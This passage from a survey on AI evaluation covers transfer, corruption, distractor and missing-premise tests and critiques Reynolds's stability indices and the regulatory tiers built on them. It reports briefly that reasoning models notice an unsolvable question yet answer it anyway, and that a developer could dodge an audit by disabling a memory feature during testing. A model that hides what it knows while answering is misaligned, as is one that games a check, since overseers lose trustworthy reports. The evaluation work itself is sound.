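A hint can also make a system apply a method where it doesn't belong. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, a 2025 experiment with people and GPT-4, used the radiation story as a possible source of analogies. GPT-4 claimed to use the story in none of 30 cases without a hint and in 29 with one, although it was the right analogy in only 15. The stories in which the ship's figures agree guard against this, since a hinted system should do the sum and find nothing wrong. The evaluator can also add problems that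 only look proportional. For example, if 13 musicians play a piece in 31 minutes, 26 musicians still need 31 minutes. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger in human experts, who can misjudge a neighbouring field because it shares their own field's vocabulary but works differently.

### Unfamiliar tasks for a finished model

One line of research gives an unmodified model tasks that differ from the usual ones. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks and called the results counterfactual tasks. In ordinary arithmetic 46 + 35 = 81, but in base 9, which has no digit 9, the answer is 82. To check that a model understood the new rule, they asked a simpler question, such as which number follows 38 in base 9 (40). This check serves the same purpose as testing the target knowledge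 alone.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time. All did substantially worse under the unusual rules, and accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects, 99% were valid for upright objects but only 62% for upside-down ones. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap between its accuracy under the usual and unusual rules but didn't close it. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity mattered. But Wu and colleagues admit that the unusual versions may also be inherently harder, since numbers in base 9 tend to have more digits. Models that did well under the normal rules also tended to do better under the new ones, so some of the skill carried over.

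These models are long out of date. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a more recent test, with 80 programming problems and five deliberately awkward languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the best score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved with up to five attempts and feedback from running its code.

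The errors differed between languages. In the three rarest languages, including Whitespace, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts weren't valid programs, so it hadn't mastered the language well enough for its algorithms to be tested. In Brainfuck, its programs more often ran but did the wrong thing. Sharma and Chopra called the low scores a real capability ceiling.

The ceiling lasted about three months, until June. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, then reported results on problems from the same benchmark for coding agents that could edit files, run programs and keep their work. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, compared with an average of about 5% for its best scores in those languages in the earlier study. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5,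 solved 11.3%.

In Brainfuck and another of the languages, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that produced the required code, and they did much worse when the researchers forbade this. They had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one instead of becoming fluent in the new language. That is a sensible way to use a skill in a new domain, but it doesn't show that they can write Brainfuck directly. The researchers also gave three weaker agents written advice about the strategy, which made little difference, and Python helper code taken from Opus's work, which sharply improved two of them. Those two apparently needed more help carrying out the strategy than recognising that it applied.

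In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to hold the reasoning constant while changing the knowledge required. They built 144 pairs of science problems in which both problems require the same steps but different facts. One might be to find the pressure of a gas and the other the acidity of a solution. In both, the model recalls a formula, substitutes the figures and calculates. If the model solves only one problem in a pair, they attribute the gap to missing knowledge.

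The design is useful, but their own example shows how hard it is to match difficulty. The gas problem needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem also needs a square root and a logarithm. Their main finding, that reasoning mostly improves how models use knowledge, is also weaker than it looks. They compared models with and without a reasoning mode, or with a similar model trained to reason. They based this finding on the 69 problem pairs where reasoning helped, because in 63 of them it helped with only one of the two problems.

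However, chance would produce much the same pattern. For one model, Qwen3-32B, turning on reasoning corrected 21 of the 288 answers and made 20 correct ones wrong. If the 21 corrections had fallen at random, about 96% of the pairs with any correction would have had only one, compared with the actual 89.5%.

### Training on one subject and testing another

Nobody can say where a finished model learned to calculate, since it may have learned from stories about ships as well as from textbooks. A researcher has more control in a training study, which tests a model on several subjects, trains it on one, and then tests it on all of them again.

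*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of generalisation in mathematics. Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on a more complex problem of the same type. Compositional generalisation means combining skills learned separately. Transformative generalisation means switching to a different method when the familiar one becomes impractical. For example, counting the five-letter strings that can be made from four As, four Bs and four Cs takes a long time by listing the cases. It is quicker to count all 3⁵ = 243 five-letter strings of As, Bs and Cs and subtract the three that use one letter five times, which leaves 240.

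The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on 1,000 problems in each setting. This method rewards the model when its attempts reach the right answer.

| Kind | Training | Test | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Simple logic puzzles | Harder logic puzzles | Up 53 points |
| Exploratory | Simple geometry | Harder geometry | Up 8 points |
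| Compositional | Common factors of integers and roots of polynomials, separately | Problems that combine the two | No gain |
| Transformative | Ranks of matrices by a familiar method | Matrices that call for another method | Down 30 points, from 70% |

The compositional test comes closest to the four conditions because it measures each skill alone and the two combined. But without a hint, it can't show whether the model failed to see that both skills applied or couldn't combine them. The drop in performance on matrix problems shows that practice in one method can make a model worse at problems that need another. These results come from one small model after brief training, so they don't establish the limits of current leading models.

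In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model on mathematics helps it with other subjects. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
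| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning also improved at science and programming, while the other got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Testing only mathematics would not have revealed most of this difference.

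The huge gain in planning is suspicious because it appears under both methods. The original model had no training in following instructions, so it may have known some answers but not given them in the expected form. This gain also distorts the study's Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index is 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 741.5 for a third copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning. Yet the third copy improved least at mathematics and got worse at programming and medicine. The separate scores are much more informative than the index, because a small gain in mathematics makes the denominator small and nearly all of the numerator comes from the planning test.

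One way to rule out the effect of format is to use a test whose format the model has already mastered. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before this training, the model scored 83% on GSM8K and gave its answers in the right form. Training that included reinforcement learning raised the score to 88%, while imitation alone resulted in 82%. The gain is good evidence that something besides format carried over, though only from one part of mathematics to another.

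Transfer also depends on which subject the model is trained on and which it is tested on. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but training on other subjects mostly left it near 30%. The researchers suspect that logic puzzles were rare in the model's original training. If so, some apparent transfer between mathematics and science may come from the new training bringing out abilities the model already had in both.

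### Showing that a domain is new

To claim that a model carried a skill into a new domain, an evaluator needs to know that the domain was missing from the training data. Most developers don't disclose that data, so the available evidence supports narrower claims.

If private tasks haven't leaked, the model can't have seen those particular questions. Dated material can rule out prior exposure without secrecy. Sharma and colleagues explain that LiveCodeBench tags each programming problem with its release date, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training data ended. The evaluator still has to trust the developer's stated cutoff date and turn web search off. Even a recently published problem may require only a method from an old textbook.

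Invented rules provide better evidence of novelty, but an invented rule may already exist elsewhere. Wu and colleagues made up a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, as R and MATLAB already do. Renaming litres and minutes would provide even weaker evidence, because it only rewords the problem.

A better test adds a rule that changes the calculation. Suppose a pump moves 142 litres in each working minute but rests every fifth minute. In 31 minutes it rests six times and works for 25 minutes, so it moves 3,550 litres. A system that answers 4,402 has not applied the rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of fine-tuned models disregarding an altered premise in this way and relying on what they had memorised. The evaluator should also run the test without stating the rule. If the system still answers 3,550 more often than chance would predict, it has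 seen the rule before or can guess it.

Sharma and Chopra's evidence is that little public code exists in these languages. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. They add that AI developers have no commercial reason to train on such languages. This makes heavy exposure unlikely, but the count doesn't cover private training data, and a developer could generate any number of Brainfuck programs and check them automatically. A well-known benchmark would give developers a reason to do so. Scarcity also doesn't show whether a model struggles with these languages because they are unfamiliar or because their inventors meant them to be hard to use.

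A few open models come with their training text, which the evaluator can search, but a search for the ship story's wording would miss a different story with the same contradiction. If the evaluator wrote the stories last month and kept them private, a good score shows that the model can find a hidden sum in stories it hasn't read, although it has certainly read about ships and unreliable narrators.

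## Corrupting the input or leaving part of it out

A corruption test measures whether a system can still work out the task when its input is damaged. It keeps the subject the same, whereas a transfer test moves a skill to an unfamiliar subject. Evaluators use "corruption" for three different operations: adding noise (such as typing errors, blur or background sound), adding irrelevant material, and leaving out something the task needs.

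| Operation | The pump problem afterwards | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | "A pmup moves 1,846 litres of watre in 13 minutes. How mnay litres does it move in 31 minuts at the same rate?" | 4,402 litres |
| Irrelevant material | The original, plus "The pump weighs 48 kilograms and the tank it fills holds 6,000 litres." | 4,402 litres |
| Missing information | The original without "in 13 minutes" | No answer is possible without the time |

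A confident answer of 4,402 is right when the input contains noise or irrelevant material but wrong when information is missing, so an average over all three conditions would mean very little.

A careless change can turn one operation into another. If a smudge hides the 4 in 1,846, the noise has removed information. A system might still answer 4,402, because 4 is the only digit that makes the total divide evenly by 13, but it would be guessing that textbook problems work out to whole numbers. If the tank held 4,000 litres, it would be full after 28 minutes, so its size would affect the answer. To prevent such changes, *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) requires the language model that writes the distracting sentences to leave every original sentence unchanged, then solve the new version to confirm that the answer is the same.

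### Severity levels and ImageNet-C

A score at a single level of corruption is of little use, because fog, for example, can be too thin to matter or thick enough to hide everything. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which uses photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of whether a program can name the object in a picture. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to these photographs, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

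Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each system's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For one type of corruption:

corruption error = sum of the system's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. A relative version first subtracts each system's error rate on clean images from its error rate at every level. Here is an invented example for fog.

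| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Newer network | 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% | 70% | 82% | 280 |

The newer network's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%. Its relative corruption error is (280 − 5 × 20)/(350 − 5 × 40), or 120%. It makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does, but fog raises its error rate more. In the real results, ResNet-50, a later network, showed the same pattern, with a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a relative one of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in general but hardly any better at handling corrupted images.

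For someone who has to label foggy photographs, the absolute score is the better guide. The relative score shows whether fog is a particular difficulty, but it favours systems that scored low to begin with. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, compared 17 robot control models. π0 lost the fewest points when the researchers changed the conditions before a task started, 25.1 on average. But it had succeeded in only 63.8% of the unaltered tasks, so it ended at 38.6%, the second-lowest score. MolmoAct2 lost 26.0 points and ended at 71.2%, the highest score.

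Severity levels need checking, because each label describes a setting in the software, and difficulty may not rise with it. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), an effect that imitates frosted glass lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 8.9 points at low severity but only 4.6 at medium, though this difference may be due to chance.

Testing too few levels of corruption can also hide a difference. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports the percentage of words that two speech recognisers got wrong as music and noise grew louder. At 0 decibels the speech and the noise carry equal energy, and at −5 decibels the noise carries about three times as much as the speech.

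| Speech relative to noise | 25 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 1.96% | 2.15% | 2.62% | 4.82% | 12.21% |
| Canary | 2.01% | 2.29% | 2.80% | 5.08% | 19.38% |

An evaluator who stopped at 0 decibels would call the two nearly equal. In a room, the ratio also depends on echoes, so *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark of distant speech, measures it at the simulated microphone. The benchmark sorts recordings into three bands, for adverse, effortful and comfortable listening, and discards those that fall between bands.

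### Testing people at the same levels

We can't learn anything about a system from its failure on a task that people fail too. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants on conversations between several people. In some tasks, the necessary facts were only in background speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19.8% of these tasks in English, compared with 66.8% of all the English tasks. The low score could reflect a weakness in the model, if people got nearly all of the same tasks right, or recordings that nobody could follow, if people also passed only about 20%. The comparison has to cover every sound level, because a wide gap between people and the model in mild noise may close in heavy noise.

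Heavy noise can also change which response is right. Xiong and colleagues expect an assistant that can't recover the facts to say so instead of inventing an answer, so with enough noise the test becomes one of how the assistant handles missing information.

Human accuracy on distorted images also depends on how the test is run. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. They made the strongest distortions severe enough that either people or a standard vision model did no better than chance. The best models matched or beat the best people, though the people might have done better with more time.

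### Typing errors and distracting text

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing errors. For example, it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and it swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. It never changes numbers, so the correct answers stay the same. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words. In the 23-word pump problem, rates of 10%, 40% and 70% would mean 2, 9 and 16 errors.

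Zhao and colleagues tested 18 small open models in up to 12 languages. With typing errors at the 10% rate, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from just over 50% to about 45%, but their score for judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed. On school mathematics, their average score fell from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the 70% rate. The researchers conclude that typing errors do the most harm when a task needs several steps of reasoning. People judged how natural the errors looked but didn't solve the problems, so it is unknown how much their scores would also fall at the 70% rate.

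In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to questions from 11 datasets. The text was a random document, a random conversation, or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to seem relevant. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on three of the datasets.

| Added text | Questions about several documents | Competition mathematics | Customer service with tools |
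|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| Random document | 81.0% | 81.3% | 70.4% |
| Random conversation | 82.8% | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| Hard negative | 33.0% | 83.2% | 25.2% |

The hard negatives hardly affected performance on the mathematics but greatly reduced it on the questions about documents, possibly because a text that resembles the right document can also contradict it. Such a text is false evidence, like the corrupted entries in a retrieval store. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help the model, and an evaluator should also filter out any that change the correct answer.

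Their headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is misleading. It comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and compares harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score. This model fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on the customer-service test, which accounts for most of the drop. Its ordinary average over the 11 datasets fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss with hard negatives is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary average.

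Lee and colleagues also gave models agent software with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The software raised scores on the clean questions but lowered them when any distracting text was present. The researchers think it made the models more likely to accept whatever information they were given and to carry early mistakes into later steps.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a premise as missing if the question has exactly one valid answer with it but not without it. The researchers deleted one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems, and people discarded the versions that were still solvable. A model was counted as abstaining if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing number.

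| Model | Abstained when a number was missing | Tokens written, number missing | Tokens written, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer, both wrote more than twice as much when the problem had no solution. R1's extra reasoning rarely led to the right response. R1 did much better when the question was unrelated to the story before it, such as a question about pencils after a story about cookies, and responded correctly 84.3% of the time.

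These models are long out of date, but newer models have the same problem. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* and found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. In May 2026, Gu, Li and colleagues reported in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that the leading models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information.

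Gu and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. Qwen3-30B noticed the gap in 52.9% of the incomplete questions but abstained on only 21.1%, or about 40% of those where it noticed the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had already found that reasoning models notice that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. An evaluator who reads only final answers can't tell whether a model missed the gap or noticed it and answered anyway.

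A simple instruction to check first for missing information raised Qwen3-30B's abstention rate to 65.8% but lowered its accuracy on complete questions from 97.5% to 94.0%. With special training, the abstention rate was 72.4% and accuracy on complete questions was 93.4%. As with the two versions of the ship story, the evaluator should give credit only if the system handles both the incomplete question and the complete one correctly, so that refusing everything earns no credit.

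If "in 13 minutes" is left out of the question, a system could correctly reply that the answer is 57,226 litres divided by the number of minutes the pump took. The evaluator should mark this as correct, and decide beforehand how to mark an answer that openly assumes a time.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, analysed 83 people's answers to a set of 24 questions. People spotted unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on each kind. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did worse than people, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The models' reasoning usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter, and continued after that.

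People and models also made different mistakes. A person asked who the prime minister is, with no country given, may name their own country's. A model is more likely to make up a typical value for a missing number, such as an hour for the pump.

The same test works for speech. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) masks spoken numbers in recordings from existing benchmarks. If a recogniser still outputs the right number, it can't have got it from the sound of the number, and may have memorised the benchmark. Adding an echo weakens this test, because some of that sound can spill past the mask.

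### Disturbances in the middle of a task

The tests described so far damage the input before the system starts. A robot whose surroundings change mid-task, or an agent whose tools fail halfway through, also has to notice the change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests robots with 22 changes made before a task begins and 20 made during it, such as moving an object or shifting the camera. The changes made during the task lowered the 17 models' success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average.

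Some changes can be present from the start of a task or happen during it, and neither form is always harder. The model LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container that should receive an object was in an unusual place from the start, but 29.2% of the time when the container moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change was there from the start and 60.8% when it happened during the task. Perhaps the robot had already seen what it needed before the camera moved, while the moving container made its plan out of date. Testing only one form would have given a wrong idea of how the model handled the other.

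The researchers also froze the camera image at the moment of the disturbance to test whether the models used what they saw afterwards. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with a live image and never with a frozen one, so it made little use of the new information. Pausing the robot after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five models and lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT.

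In the most dramatic result, Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time with one change and 99.2% with another, but only 12.9% with both. Independent failures would have given about 87%. The researchers conclude that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations. But all five models they tested on this pair scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, although they are built quite differently. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a score near one in eight would be expected if the combination had made seven of them impossible. A person could check this by attempting the tasks with the simulated robot.

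### Synthetic and natural damage

Most of these tests damage the input with software, because the evaluator can then control the severity and knows the right answer. It is much less certain that the results predict how well a system handles real damage.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested classifiers on the small changes that occur naturally in video. They chose 3,139 frames from two video collections and compared each with up to 20 neighbours, all within about a third of a second. Four people reviewed the pairs and removed those that looked noticeably different. A classifier got credit only if it was right on every remaining neighbour, which makes the losses larger than averaging across neighbours would. The median loss in accuracy was 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other.

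Training on synthetic noise or blur didn't reduce these losses from natural damage. On the first collection, the median loss was 15.0 points for ordinary classifiers and 15.6 for those with the extra training. On the second, it was 13.2 and 16.6. These results don't show whether a synthetic test ranks systems in the right order. An evaluator would have to check that by running the same systems on both kinds of damage.

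Synthetic damage can make a system look worse than it is. Zhao and colleagues found that models coped better with their human-like typing errors than with random ones, possibly because the training text was full of real typing errors. Synthetic damage can also make a system look better than it is. Li and colleagues point out that pictures collected from the web already include plenty of blur and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model has seen such damage before. So they invented six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller ones. These are better tests of how a model handles something new, but a depot's camera will never produce them.

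Where real damaged inputs exist, the evaluator can test systems on those instead. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) groups real recordings by their estimated background noise and reports the error rate for each group. The noisiest recordings may also have different speakers or subjects, so noise might not explain the whole difference. A depot could collect a few hundred real photographs of its pump logs, have people read them, and compare several systems on these and on artificially blurred copies of clean logs. If the systems rank in the same order on both sets, the blurred copies are a reasonable substitute for that kind of damage.

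## Scoring the results and finding the cause of a drop

Testing ten domains at baseline and under three perturbations produces 40 scores. Reynolds condenses such results into a few indices between 0 and 1, which are easy to compare but can hide the collapse of an entire ability.

### The profile index and the level measure

The profile stability index, or pCSI, measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. For each perturbation, the evaluator calculates the correlation *r* between the ten baseline scores and the ten altered ones. A correlation of 1 means that the pattern survived, 0 that no trace of it remains, and −1 that strengths and weaknesses swapped places. Correlations don't average well, so Reynolds first applies Fisher's transformation, arctanh(*r*), which stretches the ends of the scale. The evaluator averages the transformed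 values, reverses the transformation and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1:

pCSI = (1 + tanh(average of arctanh(*r*))) ÷ 2

A system that lost half its score in every domain would keep its pattern, so Reynolds requires a second figure for the overall level:

level = average over perturbations of min(1, mean altered score ÷ mean baseline score)

Reynolds illustrates pCSI with a system that scores 80 for general knowledge, 75 for reading and writing, 70 for mathematics, 85 for reasoning, 72 for working memory, 45 for memory storage, 50 for memory retrieval, 68 for visual processing, 60 for auditory processing and 90 for speed. If the evaluator disconnects a database and only memory retrieval changes, falling from 50 to 10, the correlation between the scores before and after is 0.88, so pCSI is 0.94. The mean score falls from 69.5 to 65.5, so the level is also 0.94. Reynolds counts a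 pCSI of 0.85 or more as robust, so this system would qualify despite losing four fifths of its retrieval score.

The index is so high because retrieval was already a weak point, so a further drop there barely changes the pattern. If reasoning had fallen by the same 40 points, from 85 to 45, pCSI would have been 0.82. Reynolds also offers a weighted level measure that gives central abilities more weight. His illustrative weights give retrieval only 7%, so the weighted level is even higher, at 0.96.

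He also recommends calculating two other measures of similarity, Spearman's rank correlation and cosine similarity. If all three give similar values, he considers the result robust to the choice of measure. Here, both additional measures come to 0.99 on his scale. The values are similar because all three mostly measure the shape of the profile, which a collapse in one weak domain hardly changes.

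The psychologists Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, warned that reducing a profile to an index loses information. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, compared 88 measures on people's ratings of their emotions. They advise against the ordinary correlation, which Reynolds uses by default, because it behaved differently from one dataset to the next. For researchers who are unsure what kind of similarity matters, they suggest trying very different measures, such as a rank correlation and the average distance between scores. In the retrieval example, the average distance is 4 points, which is accurate but doesn't show that one domain lost 40.

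An overall score can hide changes in real data too. In the preliminary run of Kaplan's drift study, the overall score stayed the same even though two of the seven kinds of behaviour clearly shifted.

Two profiles can also correlate highly because both follow a common pattern. Researchers who compare couples therefore subtract the average person's profile first, as in *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*. Language models have a common pattern too. GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores in the Hendrycks framework correlate at 0.61, so if a perturbation turned GPT-5 into GPT-4, pCSI would still be 0.80. The level measure would show the loss, at 0.47.

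### Thresholds and uncertainty

A pCSI of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of zero, so the reorganization is already complete, although Reynolds describes a value near 0.5 as "halfway to random reorganization". His test for contortion has the same problem. He treats a pCSI above 0.7 as a preserved profile, which requires a correlation of only 0.4. If disconnecting a search engine cut the example system's general knowledge from 80 to 20, pCSI would be 0.73 and the profile would count as preserved. He treats a pCSI below 0.5 as a collapse, which requires a negative correlation, meaning that the system's strengths tend to become its weaknesses.

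The estimate is also very uncertain. For ten domains, Reynolds gives the standard error of the average transformed correlation as 1/√(7 × number of perturbations), which is 0.38 with one perturbation. If the measured pCSI is 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.91, which includes values he calls collapse and values he calls robustness.

More perturbations narrow the interval, but their errors aren't independent because they all share one baseline. Reynolds therefore also recommends resampling the perturbations, which gives an interval of zero width when there is only one perturbation. More seriously, the formula treats the ten domains as a random sample from a larger set, when they are the whole list. The uncertainty that matters comes from the questions within each domain, so an evaluator who wants an interval for pCSI should resample those questions.

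Fisher's transformation fails when a correlation is exactly 1, because arctanh(1) is infinite. Reynolds's example of a system that loses half its score in every domain has a correlation of exactly 1, so his formula breaks down. Correlations close to 1 also inflate the average. If one perturbation is nearly harmless, with a correlation of 0.999, and two others destroy the pattern completely, pCSI is 0.93, whereas a plain average of the correlations would give 0.67.

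An even profile creates the opposite problem, because pCSI can be low when nothing has changed. Suppose a system's true scores are all near 80, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points to each measured score. Two runs of this unchanged system would have a correlation of about 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, and a pCSI of about 0.65. If all ten scores were equal, the correlation would be undefined. Systems that approach full marks everywhere will have even profiles, so pCSI becomes less useful as systems improve.

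Human test results show how unreliable profiles can be. Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2021), in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, analysed the scores of 114 gifted students who took an intelligence test twice, six months apart. Scores for particular abilities had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two sittings, but the profile as a whole had a reliability of only 0.53. This is (0.79 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), where 0.55 is the average correlation between different abilities. When abilities are correlated, the differences between them are small and mostly noise. Adjusting for the narrow range of ability in a gifted class raised the profile's reliability to 0.71.

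The students' scores also rose by about 8 points on average. Breit and colleagues use separate statistics for the average change, each person's change, each person's rank among the others, and each person's own pattern of strengths, because scores can be stable in one of these respects but not in another.

### Self-correction and the combined index

Reynolds's error-decay index, eCSI, measures whether a system corrects its mistakes. The system typically gets five attempts at a task, with feedback in between, and the index uses only tasks with an initial error rate of at least 20%. The index is the share of the initial error that the system eliminates, multiplied by one minus backsliding, which is the share of the error rate's total movement that was upward. If the error rates are 80%, 60%, 70%, 40% and 20%, the system has eliminated 75% of its initial error. The rate moved by 80 points, 10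 of them upward, so backsliding is 0.125 and eCSI is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

A system can get a perfect eCSI of 1 by guessing and eliminating each option it learns is wrong. On questions with four options, its error rates over five attempts will be 75%, 50%, 25%, 0% and 0%. Choosing tasks that the system has just failed also inflates the index, because some of those failures were bad luck. The evaluator should use open-ended questions and compare the result with five attempts without feedback.

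The combined index is the geometric mean of pCSI, eCSI and the retention index, dCSI:

CSI = (pCSI × dCSI × eCSI)^(1/3)

Reynolds multiplies the three because he thinks that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. He replaces any value of zero with one millionth so that measurement noise can't reduce the whole index to zero, but this does little to limit the effect of noise. If pCSI and eCSI are both 0.9 and retention is zero, the combined index is 0.009. If measured retention rises to 0.01, perhaps through one lucky guess, the index rises to 0.20. Any frozen model that learns only new facts and has no memory feature will score about 0.01, however well its other abilities hold up.

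Reynolds asks evaluators to publish the three components beside the combined figure. He also says that nobody can yet call a particular value good or bad, because no one has measured how the indices vary across models.

### The regulatory tiers

Reynolds suggests that regulators could combine the index with a capability score, weighted by how central each domain is to intelligence. He describes the thresholds below as templates.

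| Tier | Capability score | Combined index | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85, and retention above 0.7 after 72 hours | Independent safety audits and testing by outsiders who try to make the system misbehave |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9, and every component above a threshold based on people | Deployment restrictions, alignment testing and a study of effects on society |

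A system reaches a tier only if it meets every requirement for that tier. Under Reynolds's illustrative weights, a frozen model that scored 95% in nine domains and zero for memory storage would have a capability score of 88%, well above the requirement for Tier B. But its combined index would be about 0.01, too low even for Tier A. The model could still find flaws in software or help someone make a weapon, because neither task requires it to remember earlier conversations.

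Reynolds requires both because, he argues, developers could reach a single capability threshold by training on benchmark material and adding tools and long contexts, without building a robustly intelligent system. He also predicts that the more stable of two systems with similar snapshot scores will do better in use. If both were required, regulators would concentrate on systems whose abilities survive outside the laboratory.

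This makes sense for deciding which systems deserve to be called generally intelligent, and Tier C is named "General-Purpose Designation". But the tiers also impose obligations, so a developer who wants to avoid an audit would prefer to stay below the threshold and could get a low stability score by turning the memory feature off for the test. Reynolds designed the scheme to stop developers from reaching a threshold by unfair means.

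In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead treat poor reliability as a reason for more restrictions. An organization might require a minimum level of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a restricted trial into ordinary use, and require more of agents that act without human approval. A regulator could adopt both ideas by letting capability alone trigger the audit, then using stability to decide which uses to allow.

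### A loss for each domain

The evaluator can report the loss in each domain under each perturbation, with an interval, instead of a single index. Rabanser and colleagues partly do this. They use the same capped ratio as Reynolds's level measure, but calculate it separately for tool faults, changes in the environment and reworded instructions. They then average the three, but leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

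The paired method used for the calculator test gives an interval for each domain. According to Wang, its approximation is suitable when there are more than about 100 questions.

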